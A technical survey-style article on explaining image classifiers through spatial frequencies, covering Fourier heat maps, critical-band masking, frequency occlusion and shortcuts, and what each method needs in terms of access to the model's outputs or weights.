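# Frequency-based explanations of image classifiers with and without access to the network's weights

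## Spatial frequency, explanations and levels of access

An image classifier is a program that labels what an image shows, usually with a confidence score. Current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers called weights. Reading the weights does not explain why one photograph was labelled "lighthouse" and another "sea", so researchers look for explanations that trace an answer back to something a person can inspect, most often pixels or regions of the image. A frequency-based explanation uses spatial frequencies instead, which describe how fast brightness varies across the image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture.

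Low and high spatial frequencies each hold enough information for a model to classify images. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested models on filtered versions of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. With only the lowest frequencies left, the images looked like simple globs of colour, but accuracy passed 30%. With only high frequencies left, people could make out almost nothing in the images, but accuracy passed 50%. People therefore can't tell which frequencies a given model uses just by looking at the images. Some methods for finding out need only images and the model's outputs, while others need access to the network's internals, which owners of commercial models rarely provide.

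### Splitting an image into waves

Take a row of four pixels with brightness 9, 7, 1 and 1. It is a sum of four fixed patterns, each multiplied by a number:

(9, 7, 1, 1) = 4.5 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + 4 × (1, 0, −1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 0, −1) + 0.5 × (1, −1, 1, −1)

The flat pattern's multiplier is the row's mean, 4.5. The two middle patterns are the same slow wave, one cycle across the row, shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The last pattern changes sign at every pixel, which is the fastest variation four pixels can represent. Each multiplier is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the row and the pattern, divided by the sum of the pattern's squared values. For the last pattern, this gives (9 − 7 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

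The multipliers 4 and 3 combine into a single slow wave with an amplitude (height) of √(4² + 3²) = 5 and a phase (position within the cycle) of about 37 degrees, which puts its crest roughly four tenths of a pixel to the right of the first pixel. Sliding the row one pixel to the right, with the last value wrapping around to the front, gives (1, 9, 7, 1). The amplitudes stay at 4.5, 5 and 0.5 because the row still contains the same amount of each wave, but the slow wave's phase moves to 127 degrees because the wave now sits one pixel further right.

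This is the discrete Fourier transform. It turns four numbers into four new ones, and adding the patterns back together returns the row exactly. It also preserves squared length, which engineers call energy, because the patterns are perpendicular to one another and Pythagoras' theorem applies. The squares of the pixels add up to 81 + 49 + 1 + 1 = 132, and the squared lengths of the flat part, the slow wave and the fast wave add up to 81 + 50 + 1 = 132. An experimenter can therefore add waves of equal strength at different frequencies and know that each one changes the pixels by the same total amount.

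For an image X of $d_1 \times d_2$ pixels the waves run in two directions, and the transform is

$$\mathcal{F}(X)[u,v] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_1 d_2}} \sum_{m,n} X[m,n]\, e^{-2\pi i\,(um/d_1 + vn/d_2)}$$

where u and v count the cycles down and across. Each value is a complex number that packs an amplitude and a phase together. The set of wave patterns is the Fourier basis. An image 224 pixels square, a common input size, has 50,176 coefficients per colour channel, so researchers often group neighbouring frequencies into bands and treat each band as one unit.

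In the toy row the flat part holds 61% of the energy, the slow wave 38% and the fast wave under 1%. Photographs also hold most of their energy at low frequencies. Neighbouring pixels mostly show the same surface in the same light, so brightness changes little between them and jumps sharply only at the comparatively few places where two surfaces meet. Yin and colleagues found this pattern when they averaged the spectra of the validation images in CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, describe the decline as an approximate 1/f power spectrum, where f is frequency. Vision scientists more often apply 1/f to the amplitude, which makes the power, its square, fall as about 1/f². Under that steeper law, each band from one frequency to twice that frequency holds about the same energy. In a 224-pixel image, the lowest eighth of the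 frequency range, about one coefficient in 64, then holds more than half of the energy, excluding the mean.

Kitessa and Zhao accordingly space their bands logarithmically, in 12 rings around the zero frequency, and describe an image by the share of energy in each ring $\Omega_k$:

$$E_k = \frac{\sum_{\Omega_k} |\mathcal{F}(X)|^2}{\sum_{\text{all but the mean}} |\mathcal{F}(X)|^2}$$

Whether a disturbance counts as high-frequency or low-frequency also depends on the image it is added to. Random pixel noise has equal energy at every frequency, but in a photograph it is a high-frequency disturbance, because photographs have much less energy at high frequencies than at low ones and so mask the noise less there.

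The cosine transform, used in JPEG compression, avoids one problem with the Fourier transform. The Fourier transform treats an image as if its right edge touched its left edge, and any jump between them appears as high-frequency energy that no viewer would see in the picture. (Kitessa and Zhao suppress the jump by fading each image towards its borders.) The cosine transform mirrors the image at the border instead, so there is no jump. Applied to the toy row, with each pattern scaled to length one, it gives 9, 6.85, 1 and −1.75, and the squares again add up to 132. It still allows exact reconstruction and preserves length, and it needs no complex numbers. However, it loses the clean split between amplitude and phase, so a small shift of the image changes the sizes of the coefficients. It also distinguishes directions less well, because each two-dimensional cosine pattern is the product of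 a horizontal and a vertical wave and fits left-leaning and right-leaning stripes equally well.

Wavelets give up some precision about frequency to record position. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) defines a wavelet as a localised function ψ with zero mean, which the transform stretches by a scale λ and shifts to a position b, giving $\psi_{\lambda,b}(x) = \lambda^{-n/2}\,\psi((x-b)/\lambda)$ in n dimensions. With the simplest wavelet, which takes differences between neighbours, the toy row becomes 9 for the whole, 7 for the contrast between its left and right halves, 1.41 for the difference inside the left pair and 0 for the right pair. The squares still sum to 132, and the coefficients show directly that the fine variation is on the left. For an image, each level of the transform extracts horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail at one scale, then halves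 the resolution for the next level. However, each level combines all frequencies within a doubling, and the result depends on which wavelet the analyst chose. Fourier phases also keep position, but they spread it across all the coefficients, so nobody can read off which corner a texture came from. The paper's statement that Fourier transforms discard spatial context is therefore true only of the amplitudes.

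### What a frequency explanation can be about

Researchers use the term "frequency-based explanation" for answers to three separate questions. One is which frequencies a model responds to across a whole dataset. The answer is a chart, such as the Fourier heat map of Yin and colleagues, which shows the model's error rate when noise of each single frequency is added to the test images.

Other explanations concern a single decision. A model that relies on low frequencies on average may still have recognised one particular zebra by its stripes, which the average cannot show. An explanation of this kind is an attribution, which assigns each frequency or wavelet coefficient of the image a number for its share in the output. Kasmi and colleagues give the example of an elephant that a model identifies by its trunk and ears, and they separate the contributions of fine skin texture, intermediate contours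 and coarse edges in those regions.

The remaining question is which parts of the network process which frequencies. Kitessa and Zhao took activations, the intermediate values a network computes before its output, from CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used pretrained vision models. They fitted a linear formula on samples of 10,000 images to predict each frequency band's share of the energy from the activations at a given layer. The predictions were best at intermediate layers and worse towards the output. This shows where frequency information is easy to read out, but not that later layers use it.

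Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, distinguish what a network has learned to do from how it does it. The frequencies that change the network's output, over a dataset or in one image, belong to the "what". The layers and units that handle those frequencies belong to the "how", which cannot be determined just by sending the network images and observing its outputs. Suppose one program computes a weighted sum of pixels, and a second takes the Fourier transform and then computes a weighted sum of the coefficients. Because the transform is linear and reversible, the second program's weights can always be chosen so that both programs return the same number for every possible image. No set of images can then tell the programs apart, even though only the second contains parts devoted to single frequencies. Knowing a network's architecture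 can rule out some of the candidates, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the outputs.

The same literature also uses the term "spectral bias", which often refers to the order in which training fits slowly and rapidly varying functions, rather than to spatial frequency in images.

### Sensitivity and reliance

A classifier's sensitivity to a frequency is how much its output changes when someone adds something to that frequency or slightly alters it. Its reliance on the frequency is how much the output worsens when someone removes that frequency's content. Ranking frequencies by sensitivity can give the opposite order from ranking them by reliance.

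Fong and Vedaldi show the reason with a linear classifier, $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$. Its input gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel, is $w$ for every image, so it cannot identify what mattered in a particular one. Deleting parts of the image instead gives $w \odot x$, each weight times the content it applies to. The same holds for frequencies. If a linear score rises by 1 for each unit of length in the toy row's slow wave and by 3 for each unit in the fast wave, the model is three times as sensitive to the fast wave. But the row contains 7.1 units of the slow wave and only 1 of the fast wave, so removing the slow wave lowers the score by 7.1 points, while removing the fast wave lowers it by 3.

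Photographs resemble the toy row in this respect, so we should expect many models to look fragile when noise is added at high frequencies but to lose much less accuracy when those frequencies are removed. Papers do not always distinguish sensitivity to a frequency from reliance on it. Yin and colleagues measure sensitivity to added waves, then discuss whether certain training methods make a model rely more on low frequencies. They also test this idea with filters, which measure reliance more directly. Kasmi and colleagues describe gradients with respect to wavelet coefficients as showing a model's "reliance" on textures, edges or shapes, although a gradient by itself measures sensitivity.

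Reliance brings a difficulty of its own, because removal requires a decision about what to put in the gap. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and blur in place of image regions, and let an optimiser search for the smallest deletion that destroyed the model's answer. In one case the search put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted standing. The score fell because the altered image was strange, which says little about the pole. A filtered photograph is also an unusual image, and the same doubt applies to it. (Blur, incidentally, is itself a removal of high frequencies, so a pixel explanation that uses it is partly a frequency explanation already.)

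### From a label to the weights

A query sends one image to a model and reads back the answer. Black-box access allows only queries. White-box access allows reading weights and activations and computing exact gradients. The usefulness of black-box access depends heavily on what the answer contains. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), a study of how outsiders copy models, lists the possibilities in order: the label alone, the label and its score, the top few scores, all scores as probabilities, and all scores as logits, the raw values before the network turns them into probabilities. The table adds the white-box levels and gives sizes for a 1,000-class model that takes 224 × 224 pixel colour images.

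| Level of access | What one image yields |
|---|---|
| Label only | one name |
| A few top scores | perhaps five names, each with a number |
| All scores | 1,000 numbers |
| Gradients | 150,528 numbers for each score, one per pixel and colour channel |
| Activations | the output of every unit in every layer |
| Weights | everything above, plus the network itself (about 25 million numbers for ResNet-50, a standard model) |

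Most small changes to an image alter the network's scores but not its label, which changes only when the image crosses the border between two classes. Probabilities are somewhat less sensitive than the logits $z_c$. The network computes them as $p_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, so a probability near 1 hardly moves even when the logits change considerably. Someone with all the probabilities at full precision can still recover the differences between logits, because $\log(p_a/p_b) = z_a - z_b$.

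*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and weight access to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. Intermediate kinds of access can be granted separately. For example, an owner could compute gradients for an outsider without releasing the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls access "de facto white-box" when users can run any computation on a model but cannot copy it.

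The term "grey-box", for access between black-box and white-box, has no settled meaning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* counts access to sampling probabilities as grey-box, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes both logits and activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for an investigator who has a deployed system's logs and prompts but not the model's internals. Image classifiers ordinarily return scores as part of their output, so reading those scores counts as black-box access.

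### What a hosted classifier returns

Commercial image-labelling services give paying users a few top scores. According to AWS's documentation as of August 2026, *DetectLabels* returns at most 1,000 labels, each with a confidence score. It drops labels below 55% confidence unless the user sets another threshold, which can be as low as zero. When customers train their own model on the platform, AWS also returns only the custom labels above a threshold. Google Cloud returns ten labels by default, with scores from 0 to 1.

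In an example from Google's documentation, a street scene scores 0.87 for "Street", 0.85 for "Snapshot", 0.85 for "Town", 0.80 for "Night" and 0.71 for "Alley". These scores add up to about 4.1, so they cannot be the probabilities of competing classes, and the logarithm method above for recovering differences between logits does not apply. The reply also omits any label that scores below the threshold, so the experimenter knows only that its score is below that value.

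Dedicated services of this kind may be disappearing. Microsoft's Image Analysis interface also returns a confidence between 0 and 1, but Microsoft will shut it down on 25 September 2028. Its suggested replacements include SigLIP, a Google model that matches images with text, and the GPT models, which answer in prose. A general-purpose model like GPT can name what is in a picture, but a score for that name has to come from the log-probabilities of the model's output words. Providers do not reliably supply these, and without them the person studying the model has only the label. On OpenAI's developer forum, a post in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2* (January 2026), obtained them with reasoning switched off but lost them again when requesting the answer in a fixed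 format. These are users' reports on one series of models. Anthropic documented in September 2025 that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignored requests for log-probabilities.

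## Adding single frequencies and counting errors

The Fourier heat map of Yin and colleagues is a frequency explanation that requires only the classifier's predicted labels and test images with known correct answers. They add one wave at a time to a set of photographs and count how often the classifier then gets the answer wrong.

### Building the map

For every frequency (i, j) the experimenter constructs a wave $U_{i,j}$, a pattern of real numbers whose squares sum to 1. Its Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at (i, j) and at the mirror frequency (−i, −j), since a pattern of real numbers always has equal amplitudes at the two. The altered image is

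$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where v is a strength that stays the same for all frequencies and r is a random choice between +1 and −1. On colour images, Yin and colleagues alter every channel independently. The model F labels the altered image, and over n images with correct labels y the error rate is

$$H[i,j] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[F(\widetilde{X}^{(\ell)}_{i,j}) \neq y^{(\ell)}\big]$$

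Plotting H as a grid of colours, with the lowest frequencies in the middle, gives the map.

In the toy row (9, 7, 1, 1), the slow wave at unit length is (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0). Adding it at a strength of 1.41 gives (10, 7, 0, 1), or (8, 7, 2, 1) with the opposite sign. The fast wave at unit length is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and adding it at the same strength gives (9.71, 6.29, 1.71, 0.29). All these changes have a squared length of 2, so if one wave causes more errors than the other, the cause is its frequency, not the size of the change. Flipping the sign only swaps the wave's crests and troughs. The definition doesn't specify the wave's phase, and a map made with one phase leaves the positions in between untested.

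The map can rank frequencies only if the added wave is neither so weak that it changes no answers nor so strong that it ruins nearly all of them. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues found waves of norm (length) 15.7 that cut accuracy below 30%, and at norm 40 the error rate was at least 95% over a large area around the map's centre. They used 15.7 for their main ImageNet map and 4 for CIFAR-10. If the norm applies to each colour channel, as the formula suggests, the typical change per pixel is 4/32 = 0.125 of the full brightness range on CIFAR-10 and 15.7/224 = 0.07 on ImageNet, so the colours in the two maps are not comparable.

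The map also includes errors that a model makes on unaltered images. The error rate on these images is about 4% for the standard CIFAR-10 model and about 13% for the adversarially trained one, so a small difference between their maps may be unrelated to the added waves.

### What the first maps showed

The study compared three versions of one convolutional network, Wide ResNet-28-10, on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images. The version with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially, made far fewer errors at high frequencies and somewhat more at the very lowest.

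The second half of that result is hard to see on the maps, so Yin and colleagues checked it with noise confined to a 3 × 3 square of frequencies around zero. The standard model had less than half the error rate of the other two. On ImageNet, they used all 50,000 validation images and a 63 × 63 square of frequencies. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with a noise-trained one and one trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, but did not include an adversarially trained model. Noise training had the same effect as before, while AutoAugment made the model fairly tolerant of low and middle frequencies.

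These maps agree with how the models behave on more ordinary damage. Noise training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 68% to 92% on shot noise, which is high-frequency relative to photographs. It lowered accuracy on two mostly low-frequency disturbances, from 90% to 72% on fog and from 82% to 57% on reduced contrast.

### The number of queries

A frequency and its mirror give the same wave, so about half of the grid is redundant. Four of the 1,024 positions in a 32 × 32 grid are their own mirrors, so the grid has (1,024 + 4)/2 = 514 distinct frequencies. In the 63 × 63 square, only the zero frequency is its own mirror, so there are (3,969 + 1)/2 = 1,985 distinct frequencies.

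| Design | Distinct frequencies or bands | Images | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 map | 514 | 1,000 | 514,000 |
| ImageNet map, 63 × 63 square | 1,985 | 50,000 | 99,250,000 |
| Same square, fewer images | 1,985 | 1,000 | 1,985,000 |
| Every fourth frequency in each direction | 113 | 1,000 | 113,000 |
| Seven octave-wide bands | 7 | 1,000 | 7,000 |

At ten queries a second, the full ImageNet map would take 115 days, the version with 113 frequencies about three hours, and the seven bands twelve minutes.

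Using far fewer images loses little useful precision. The standard error of an error rate p is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is at most 0.2 percentage points with 50,000 images, 1.6 with 1,000 and 5 with 100. The patterns on the published maps involve differences much larger than 1.6 points, so 1,000 images should be enough to show them. Skipping frequencies is riskier, because a narrow sensitive spot could fall between the samples.

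Adding a band of noise instead of single waves could hide a model's sensitivity to one frequency, because noise of a given strength spreads over all the waves in its band and leaves each of them weak.

### Why convolutional networks react to waves

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) arrived at much the same test in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, which Yin's team calls concurrent work. They came from the opposite direction, deriving from the layers of a convolutional network that single waves should disturb it.

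A convolution computes the same weighted sum of neighbouring pixels at every position. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, so each neighbour contributes the same wave with a different phase, and the sum is the same wave again with a new amplitude. In one dimension, with weights $w_k$ and frequency u,

$$\sum_k w_k\, e^{2\pi i u(m+k)/N} = \Big(\sum_k w_k\, e^{2\pi i uk/N}\Big)\, e^{2\pi i um/N}$$

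and the bracket is the layer's gain at that frequency. With the weights (−1, 2, −1) on four pixels, the gain is 0 for the flat pattern, 2 for the slow wave and 4 for the fast one. A second identical layer makes this 0, 4 and 16. In a stack of such layers, the small change that moves the output most is therefore a single wave, with its own mixture of strengths across the colour channels. The proof also covers skip connections and normalisation layers. Layers that reduce the resolution mix a few frequencies together.

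The proof doesn't hold for real networks, which have nonlinear steps between the convolutions, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested whether the conclusion still did. For each frequency, they added a wave to a batch of images and recorded the "fool ratio", the share of images whose predicted label changed. Measuring this doesn't require correct labels, only one extra query per image to get the prediction without the wave.

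On ImageNet, adding one chosen wave to every image changed between 35% and 50% of predictions across four architectures when the wave's amplitude was limited to 10/255 of the brightness range, and between 62% and 76% when the limit was 20/255. Random noise changed 8% to 12% of predictions under the lower limit and 15% to 20% under the higher one. The vulnerability thus depends largely on the model rather than the image. But on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, even the most damaging wave changed at most 0.4% of predictions for three of the four networks.

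Changing one pixel at a time, by as much as the brightness range allows, changed almost no predictions. Comparing this with adding a wave is reasonably fair on a 32×32 image, where a wave with an amplitude of 10/255 has a norm of about 0.9 per channel and a single pixel can change by at most 1. The comparison would be unfair on a 224×224 image, where a wave with an amplitude of 20/255 has a norm of about 12.

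Tsuzuku and Sato also mapped fully connected networks, in which every unit of the first layer has its own weight for every pixel. In most cases these networks had no sensitive spots and resisted waves better than the convolutional networks did. Fully connected networks also learn different functions from the same data, so the comparison supports the architectural explanation but does not rule out others. Explaining the sensitivity required knowledge of the layers, because the queries showed only that it existed.

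The two studies' results are compatible, though they look inconsistent. Tsuzuku and Sato found ImageNet networks most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones, whereas Yin's team describe their standard ImageNet model as highly sensitive to everything except the lowest frequencies. But the 63 × 63 square Yin's team used stops at 31 cycles per image in each direction, and a 224-pixel image can hold 112, so their description applies only to the bottom quarter or so of the range.

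The earlier study also supports sampling the map sparsely. Convolution kernels, often 3 × 3 pixels, are too small to distinguish similar frequencies, so neighbouring waves tend to get similar responses. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest using this smoothness to find the wave that causes the most errors with few queries.

### Critical bands in people and networks

Hearing researchers had a related method by 1940. They played a tone under noise of different frequencies, and the frequencies that hid the tone showed which band the ear used to detect it. Vision researchers later applied this "critical-band masking" to letters. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) applied it to object recognition, testing 14 people and 76 networks on the same task.

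They converted ImageNet photographs to grey, reduced the contrast to 20% to leave room for the noise, and asked for one of 16 categories such as "bear" or "truck". The noise filled one of seven bands, each an octave wide (from one frequency to its double), with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Four strengths in each band and one condition without noise make 29 conditions. For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, converted these thresholds to steps on a scale of sensitivity, and fitted a bell curve

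$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where x counts octaves. The channel's width is the width of the curve at half its height, $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$.

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, in line with earlier measurements for letters and striped patterns. Every network's channel was wider, ranging from 2.30 octaves for ViT-B, a vision transformer, to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Subramanian and colleagues summarise this as two to four times the human width, although the widest is nearly six times. With these wider channels, networks fail under low- and high-frequency noise that people hardly notice.

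Profiling a model takes only about 1,100 queries, because each of the roughly 1,100 images appears in one condition. But with some 30 to 40 images per condition, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 8 or 9 points. The study also used the networks' probabilities, which it averaged over the fine ImageNet classes within each category. Someone with only labels could assign the top label to its category instead and would probably get a similar curve.

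The more surprising claim was that adversarial training widens the channel. This is hard to reconcile with the heat maps, where adversarial training made a model much less sensitive at high frequencies. The likely reason, according to Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, is that adversarially trained models do badly on low-contrast images even without noise. If a model's accuracy is already close to 50%, a little noise in any band pushes it below the threshold, so the channel looks wide.

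They remeasured the critical band on 48 versions of ResNet-50, dividing each accuracy by the model's accuracy on the low-contrast images before noise was added. They also used all 50,000 validation images and all 1,000 classes. In their data, the adversarially trained models cluster at the narrowest widths, the reverse of the original finding. Because they made these three changes at once, the normalisation may not explain the whole reversal, but the original finding now seems to be a result of the test conditions. With the original 29 conditions, their version would require 1.45 million queries per model.

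Subramanian and colleagues suggested that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the critical band mostly explained generalisation poorly, and that its centre frequency was unrelated to any of their benchmarks. A more direct test comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, who trained networks on images that kept the human band intact and scrambled the rest. This did not make the networks more robust to adversarial attacks, and sometimes made them less so. (They measured frequency profiles with gradient-based attacks, so that part of their study required white-box access.)

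It is also unclear whether the channel measures the frequencies an observer uses to recognise objects, as Subramanian and colleagues interpret it, because adding noise tests sensitivity. They acknowledge that removing frequencies from the image, the more direct test of use, gives different results in people.

### The smallest wave that changes the answer

A heat map fixes the strength of the wave and counts errors over many images. Someone who wants to explain one decision can fix the image and vary the strength instead, looking for

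$$v^*_{i,j}(X) = \min\{\,v > 0 : F(X + vU_{i,j}) \neq F(X)\,\}$$

A low value means that a faint wave at that frequency is enough to change this particular answer. Only labels are necessary.

The search works by bisection. The experimenter first adds the wave at the greatest strength of interest, say 16. If the label stays the same, the result is "more than 16". If it changes, the next query uses strength 8, and the one after that uses 4 if the label changed at 8 or 12 if it didn't. Six halvings narrow the range from 16 to 0.25, so the search takes seven queries including the first, or fourteen to test both signs of the wave. A profile of one image over 12 bands, using one fixed noise pattern for each band, therefore takes 168 queries plus one for the original label. A profile over all 514 CIFAR-10 frequencies takes about 7,200.

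*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) misleads classifiers using only their output labels. It runs the same search, but between the original image and one with a different label. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) uses adversarial perturbations to estimate a related quantity, the distance from an image to the border between two classes within a chosen group of directions. It links these distances to the features of the training data at different frequencies.

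Bisection assumes that the label changes once and stays changed. For a linear classifier this is always true of the original label, because the images that get a given label form a convex region, and a straight line that leaves a convex region never re-enters it. It is not guaranteed for a neural network. Suppose a wave changes "cat" to "dog" at strength 3, the label returns to "cat" at 4.5, and it changes for good at 9. A search between 0 and 10 tries 5, gets "cat", discards everything below 5 and ends up at 9, which is a real crossing but three times the smallest strength that changes the label. Testing eight or ten evenly spaced strengths before bisecting catches most such cases. It roughly doubles the number of images to classify, and can still miss a change that lasts only over a narrow range of strengths. Clipping pixels at black or white also bends the path.

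### Training on fog's frequencies

If a frequency profile captured everything relevant about a model's robustness, then training on noise with the same frequencies as fog should help with fog. Yin and colleagues tried it. They measured how strongly fog disturbs each wave on average, then generated random noise with matching strengths:

$$\text{fog noise} = \sum_{i,j} \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)\, U_{i,j}$$

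Training on this noise made the model less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as measured by its heat map. But its accuracy on foggy images fell at all five severity levels, from 0.9606 to 0.9090 at the mildest and from 0.7429 to 0.4626 at the most severe.

They suspect an asymmetry between the two ends of the spectrum. Photographs hold most of their energy at low frequencies, so a model can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much, but can't do the same with low ones. That may well be part of the explanation, but there is also a more general reason to expect failures like this. Fog noise matches fog in the strength of each wave, but doesn't reproduce how the waves combine or how they relate to the picture underneath. This would matter less for a linear score, because the effect of several waves is the sum of their separate effects. A network can respond to combined waves in ways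 that don't appear in its responses to single waves, and a heat map contains only the single-wave responses.

A heat map is reasonable evidence of how a classifier handles noise that resembles the waves used to make the map. Predictions from it about weather, blur or a new camera need checking against actual examples, which takes a few thousand more queries and is usually worthwhile.

### Vision-language models

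The maps above describe image classifiers from 2018 to 2024. Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open versions of these models, including versions of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, only by asking them questions.

The researchers showed each model noise from a single frequency band at 160 levels of contrast and asked it whether the image contained a pattern. A standard curve from vision science, $P(c) = 1 - e^{-(c/\alpha)^\beta}$, fitted the share of "yes" answers at contrast c well enough. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the contrast at which P reaches 50%.

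 Ten noise images and 25 wordings of the question for each contrast make 40,000 queries per frequency for each model.

The correlation between the shapes of the model and human curves ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, with two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL at the extremes. The wording of the question strongly affected the results for some models, particularly the InternVL2.5 family. A yes/no test also can't separate what a model detects from a general tendency to output "yes".

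Detecting noise on a blank background is a different task from recognising an object through noise, so Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also added noise of equal strength in each frequency band to photographs from ten ImageNet classes. This test is close to a heat map with coarse bands. They plot results for two models, InternVL3 with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and accuracy fell most at the frequencies where the models had been most sensitive in the detection test. They picked these two because both had a clear sensitivity peak, so it's uncertain how far the agreement extends to models with flatter curves.

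Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, tested two other vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, under 78 kinds of image corruption. High-frequency corruptions changed the models' answers least in three of the four experiments, which they present as a challenge to the view that vision models are most vulnerable to high-frequency noise. This conflicts less with the heat maps than it seems to, because the heat maps are made by adding every frequency at the same strength, while everyday corruptions put most of their energy at low frequencies. A model can be very sensitive to fine noise per unit of energy and still be affected more by a large change in brightness.

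Bucarelli and colleagues also found that padding a question with polite filler, without changing its meaning, reduced the variance of the corruption-induced changes by 70% to 81% on the 8-billion-parameter models. Some of that reduction may come from the scale, since the padded questions started with log-probabilities for the correct answer much closer to the maximum of zero, which compresses any further change. They acknowledge this and report that the correct answer's lead over the next most likely answer also widened. They explain the effect with a frequency filter computed from the model's attention, the internal weights that link words to image regions, so the explanation requires white-box access. The effect can be measured without that access if the model's answer scores are available. A heat map of a vision-language model therefore has to specify the question along with the images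 and the strength of the wave.

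## Removing frequencies and measuring the drop

A heat map measures sensitivity. Queries can also measure reliance, as long as the model returns a score for the class in question.

### One frequency at a time

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, proposed the simplest way to do this, which they call Occluded Frequency. The experimenter transforms the image x, replaces one coefficient with a baseline such as zero or a random value, transforms back and queries the model. If $H_i$ is the altered spectrum and $f^c$ is the logit of class c, frequency i gets the score

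$$O_i = f^c(x) - f^c\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(H_i)\big)$$

A positive score means the frequency supported the class, and a negative one means the logit was higher without it. The experiments used the cosine transform and removed all components of the same frequency together. If that means components with the same sum of u and v, a 32×32-pixel image has 63 groups, and explaining it takes 64 queries.

They averaged these scores over each class of CIFAR-10 for a standard ResNet and for adversarially trained ones. The lowest frequency mattered most in all the models. In the adversarially trained models, nearly all of the remaining score was also at low frequencies, and the middle and high frequencies scored close to zero. The standard model's scores were spread more widely, and in one image that it classified correctly, the low frequencies mattered little. Removing that image's top-scoring frequencies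 changed it in ways a person could hardly see.

Wang and colleagues decided against using gradients because earlier work had shown that gradient explanations can contradict each other after a tiny change to the image. They add that removing frequencies gave more consistent results in practice, but this comparison is not one of their four experiments.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason why attackers should prefer high frequencies, and this part is wrong. Proposition 1 states that the total change to the pixels is at least as large as the change to the zero-frequency coefficient, $\|x-x'\|_1 \geq |X_0 - X'_0|$. Wang and colleagues infer that disturbing low frequencies forces larger pixel changes and that disturbing high ones doesn't. But the same bound holds for every coefficient k:

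$$|X_k - X'_k| = \Big|\sum_{n} (x_n - x'_n)\, e^{-2\pi i kn/d}\Big| \leq \sum_n |x_n - x'_n|$$

By the triangle inequality, a change to the pixels can move a Fourier coefficient by at most the sum of the absolute pixel changes, because each exponential has magnitude 1. On four pixels, the changes (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both have a total size of 4. The first moves the zero-frequency coefficient by 4, and the second moves the highest-frequency coefficient by 4. An attacker therefore needs the same total pixel change to move either coefficient by a given amount.

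Their measurements of real attacks have a related weakness, because they divide the change in each coefficient by its original size, which would make even random noise look like a high-frequency attack. The occlusion scores don't depend on either argument.

### Frequency shortcuts

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) removed frequencies to explain how a network recognises a whole class. They ranked each frequency by how much its removal raised the loss on images of that class. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, so each query needs to return only that probability. They kept the top 5% of frequencies and deleted the rest from every test image. They then counted how many of the class's own images the network still recognised and how many images of other classes it now gave the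 same label. When both numbers are high, they call the set of frequencies a shortcut, because the network assigns the label largely regardless of what the picture shows.

The networks were trained on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In the table, "stylised" means that training included images whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings.

| Network and class | Own images recognised, all frequencies | Own images recognised, top 5% | Other images given this label, top 5% |
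|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18, container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-18, airliner | 96% | 8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-18 stylised, Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |
| VGG16, container ship | 96% | 70% | 42% |

The shortcuts for zebras and ships look like textures, whereas the one for cats looks like a shape. Larger networks and common kinds of data augmentation removed some shortcuts and introduced others. ResNet-50, for example, had a weaker shortcut for zebras than ResNet-18 but a new one for airliners.

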